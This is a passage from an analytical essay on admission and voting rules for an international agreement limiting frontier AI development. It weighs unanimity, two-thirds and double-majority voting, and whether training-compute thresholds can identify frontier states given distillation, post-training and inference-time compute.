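| Criteria plus two-thirds | Joins; 95% | Joins by waiver; 95% on paper, 75% in practice; dilution | Stay out; 75% | Joins; 95%, or 70% without B |
| Criteria plus double majority | Stays out; 75% | Stays out; 75% | Stay out; 75% | Stays out; 75%, or 50% without B |
| Automatic entry | Joins; 95% | Stays out; 75% | All join; 75%; capture | Joins; 95%, or 70% without B |

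### The surprising results

The double majority gives the same results as unanimity here. With only two frontier states, "more than half" of them means both, so A and B each have a veto. An agreement between the United States and China would start in this position. The two rules differ only when the objector is one of the other ten members, which could block an applicant alone under unanimity but not under the double majority.

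Changing "more than half" to "at least half" of the frontier states would make the double majority the loosest of the voting rules. B's support would then be enough to meet the frontier-state threshold, so its ally would join, C would join without inspection, and all six friendly states would get in with seven votes out of twelve.

Under the two-thirds rule, eight members waive inspection because they would rather have C in the agreement than outside it. The harm this does depends on how the others react. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that states will probably accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are restraining themselves too. If A left over the waiver, inspectors could check only B's 25%.

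C might refuse even if it has nothing to hide. Barnett notes that governments may not want foreigners in military data centres or classified research programmes, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. He also lists ways to monitor a state from outside, including satellite images, power infrastructure and records of chip sales. Members could use these whether or not C joined, so the waiver is less valuable than it looks. Under open accession, nobody would waive anything, and C would sign and then delay, much as North Korea did under the NPT.

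Automatic entry handles C in all three cases but fails with the six non-frontier states. Opening large data centres is a heavy demand on a frontier state, but a state that has none has nothing to open, so the inspectors easily confirm all six. Only five members object, and blocking entry takes eight. After four friends of B have joined, an objection needs eleven votes and only ten members remain outside the bloc, so those ten could never again keep anyone out.

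Bodies such as the Council of Europe screen for values instead. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* describes this approach as accepting a smaller membership in return for cohesion. A values test would probably have excluded some of the six, but it could also exclude China.

The two-thirds rule keeps the six out only if the members vote on them as a group. Suppose they vote on one applicant at a time, and the cautious member, which opposed admitting the group, would accept three of the six. Those three join with 8 votes of 12, 9 of 13 and 10 of 14. The cautious member then votes against the fourth, but the seven original supporters and the three newcomers make 10 of 15, which is enough. The last two join with 11 of 16 and 12 of 17. The founders could prevent this by barring states that apply in the same year from voting on one another.

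When B's ally joins over A's objection, A has little reason to leave over voting power, because the bloc has only three of thirteen votes and needs five to block. A might worry more about C's access to inspection reports, which no voting rule would limit.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose newcomers can attend meetings, appoint inspectors and receive reports, but cannot vote. The six friends of B can then join under open accession or automatic entry without changing the balance, since the bloc still has two votes out of twelve. But C, which has a fifth of frontier development, would have to accept limits that others could change without its consent. It might prefer to stay out, which would leave reach at 75%. The founders could give votes only to newcomers that are frontier states, much as the IAEA reserves Board seats for the most advanced nuclear countries. Under automatic entry,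 C would then join with a vote and the six without one.

Suspending a violator's vote affects only the case in which B blocks newcomers. Suppose two-thirds of the other eleven members can suspend the vote of a state that inspectors find in breach. That takes eight votes, and ten members are in favour, so B loses its vote. Under the double majority, A is then the only frontier state voting, so C joins and reach without B rises from 50% to 70%. Under unanimity, C still stays out, because B's one ally still votes against it.

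Suspension also has to come early. Once five friends of B have joined, suspending B would take the votes of eleven of the sixteen other members, and only ten would support it. The clause would also tempt A to seek a finding against B, because that would leave A as the only frontier state with a vote. The inspectors' independence would matter more than the size of the majority.

Barring newcomers from reopening core obligations would correct the fault in the two-thirds rule. Suppose only a unanimous vote could loosen the training limit or the duty to accept inspection. Eight members could then no longer waive inspection for C, so C would stay out until it accepted inspection. The bloc could not loosen the limit even with twenty votes out of thirty.

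Such a clause cannot force the members to keep the limit up to date. With eight of eighteen votes, the bloc could refuse every tightening while better algorithms made the same amount of computing more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The founders could instead have the limit fall by a factor of three every year unless two-thirds voted to stop it, which would take twelve votes, four more than the bloc has. If progress ran at the top of Barnett's range, however, the schedule would fall behind by a factor of twenty each year. If the danger turned out to be smaller than the founders feared, a single member could stop the others from ever raising the limit again.

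### Why a compute test can miss a frontier state

Both the double majority and a tier that reserves votes for frontier states need a test for which states count as frontier. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because developers can estimate it in advance. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. An admission test judges models that already exist, so this advantage of compute largely disappears.

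The Chinese company Moonshot shows how close to the frontier a developer with restricted access to chips can get. Fortune (2026) quotes its president as saying the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October 2026 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind the frontier by 3 December, after further American releases.

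Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, so a compute test might well have caught the main training run behind it. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that Moonshot further trained a model it had released in July. A test that counted only the main run would have shown no change between July and October. The MIRI draft, however, sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training, a tenth of its limit for new models.

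Post-training can also replace much of the main training run. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the usual pre-training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI expected later models to return to larger runs.

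Developers can also shift some of the computing from training to use, because a model can do better if it reasons for longer or tries a question many times. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The thresholds Ansari reviews, including the European Union's at 10^25, do not cover computing during use.

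Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Even if some of the accusations are unfair, distillation raises an accounting problem. If a copy draws on an American company's expensive training run, an inspector has to decide how much of that run's compute to count towards the copy.

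The same question arises with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A company in a state with few chips could start from one and stay far below any threshold. Small models are also improving quickly. *Small models, big threats* (2026) analysed more than 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that the size needed for competitive scores had fallen by as much as a factor of ten in a year. A threshold for single training runs also does not count experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that experiments and other research account for most of developers' spending on R&D computing.

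In the example, suppose C matches A's models with a tenth of A's compute. A uses 50 units, B uses 25, C uses 5 and everyone else uses 5. Measured by compute, C's share is 6%, and the agreement appears to reach 88% of frontier development without it. If frontier status required ten units, C would join the tier without votes, or have no vote in the second chamber of a double majority, although its models were as good as A's.

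There is good evidence, though, that compute remains a good guide to who leads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. It still concludes that copying, distillation and clever research probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute across the board. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the developers with the most compute gained most from better algorithms, while smaller developers gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

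Admission, however, concerns the states just behind the leaders. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. If A and B stopped at a fixed limit, a follower outside the agreement could catch up within months. A follower that mainly distilled their models would find this harder, since it would have no stronger models to copy.

A capability test would catch C directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro would qualify easily. But if the members halted development, the frontier would stop moving, more states would come within a year of it, and nearly every member might eventually count as a frontier state. A state that wanted to avoid inspection could also keep its best model private. Ansari regards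 compute as a useful first screen that is insufficient on its own. Inspectors could use it that way here, testing the models of any state that exceeded a low compute threshold or whose companies released a strong model.

### What each rule would cost the founders

Under open accession, the founders would lose control over the membership. They would probably respond by giving the body less power, because few governments would let a majority they had not chosen set limits on their companies.

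Unanimity leads to delay and side payments, and both grow with the membership. If each member has a 98% chance of accepting an applicant, as assumed earlier, even a group of twelve would accept unanimously only 78% of the time. The two-thirds rule is quicker, but outvoted members must share inspection reports with a state they distrust. A double majority protects the frontier states but gives the other members' votes less weight. Under automatic entry, members argue over the inspectorate instead, since whoever appoints the chief inspector influences who gets in.

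Giving up the veto is the concession A and B would find hardest to accept. Suppose each expects six friendly states to apply over the years. Each gains one point when a friend joins and loses one and a half when its rival's friend joins. If neither has a veto and all twelve join, each ends up three points worse off. If both have vetoes, nobody joins and neither loses anything, so both prefer to keep the veto.

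The calculation changes when C is a third frontier state. If the reach C adds is worth five points each to A and B, A gains three and a half even when C is B's ally. The founders could in principle keep their vetoes over ordinary applicants and give them up for frontier states that pass inspection. But even a government that wants C inside would like to demand something for its consent. If A and B both keep their vetoes for this reason, either can hold up an admission that would benefit them both.

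Such calculations also leave out the fact that a state cannot take back what a newcomer has learned from inspection reports, so leaving the agreement later is a poor substitute for refusing entry. Nor do they account for the fact that founders cannot know in 2026 which governments will be hostile in 2036. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only on terms that suit their security and economic interests, and they leave seats on the governing council to bargaining.

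The founders could also point to the START treaties as precedent. Under START I, according to Wasil and colleagues, the United States and Russia settled their disputes through diplomacy and a joint commission that decided by consensus. The later New START treaty had a similar commission, but by January 2023 Russia had not met the United States there since October 2021. American officials could record the breach but could not outvote Russia. A government that expects to be in their position has a reason to give up its veto in return for its rival doing the same, but only if it trusts the other members to vote with it.
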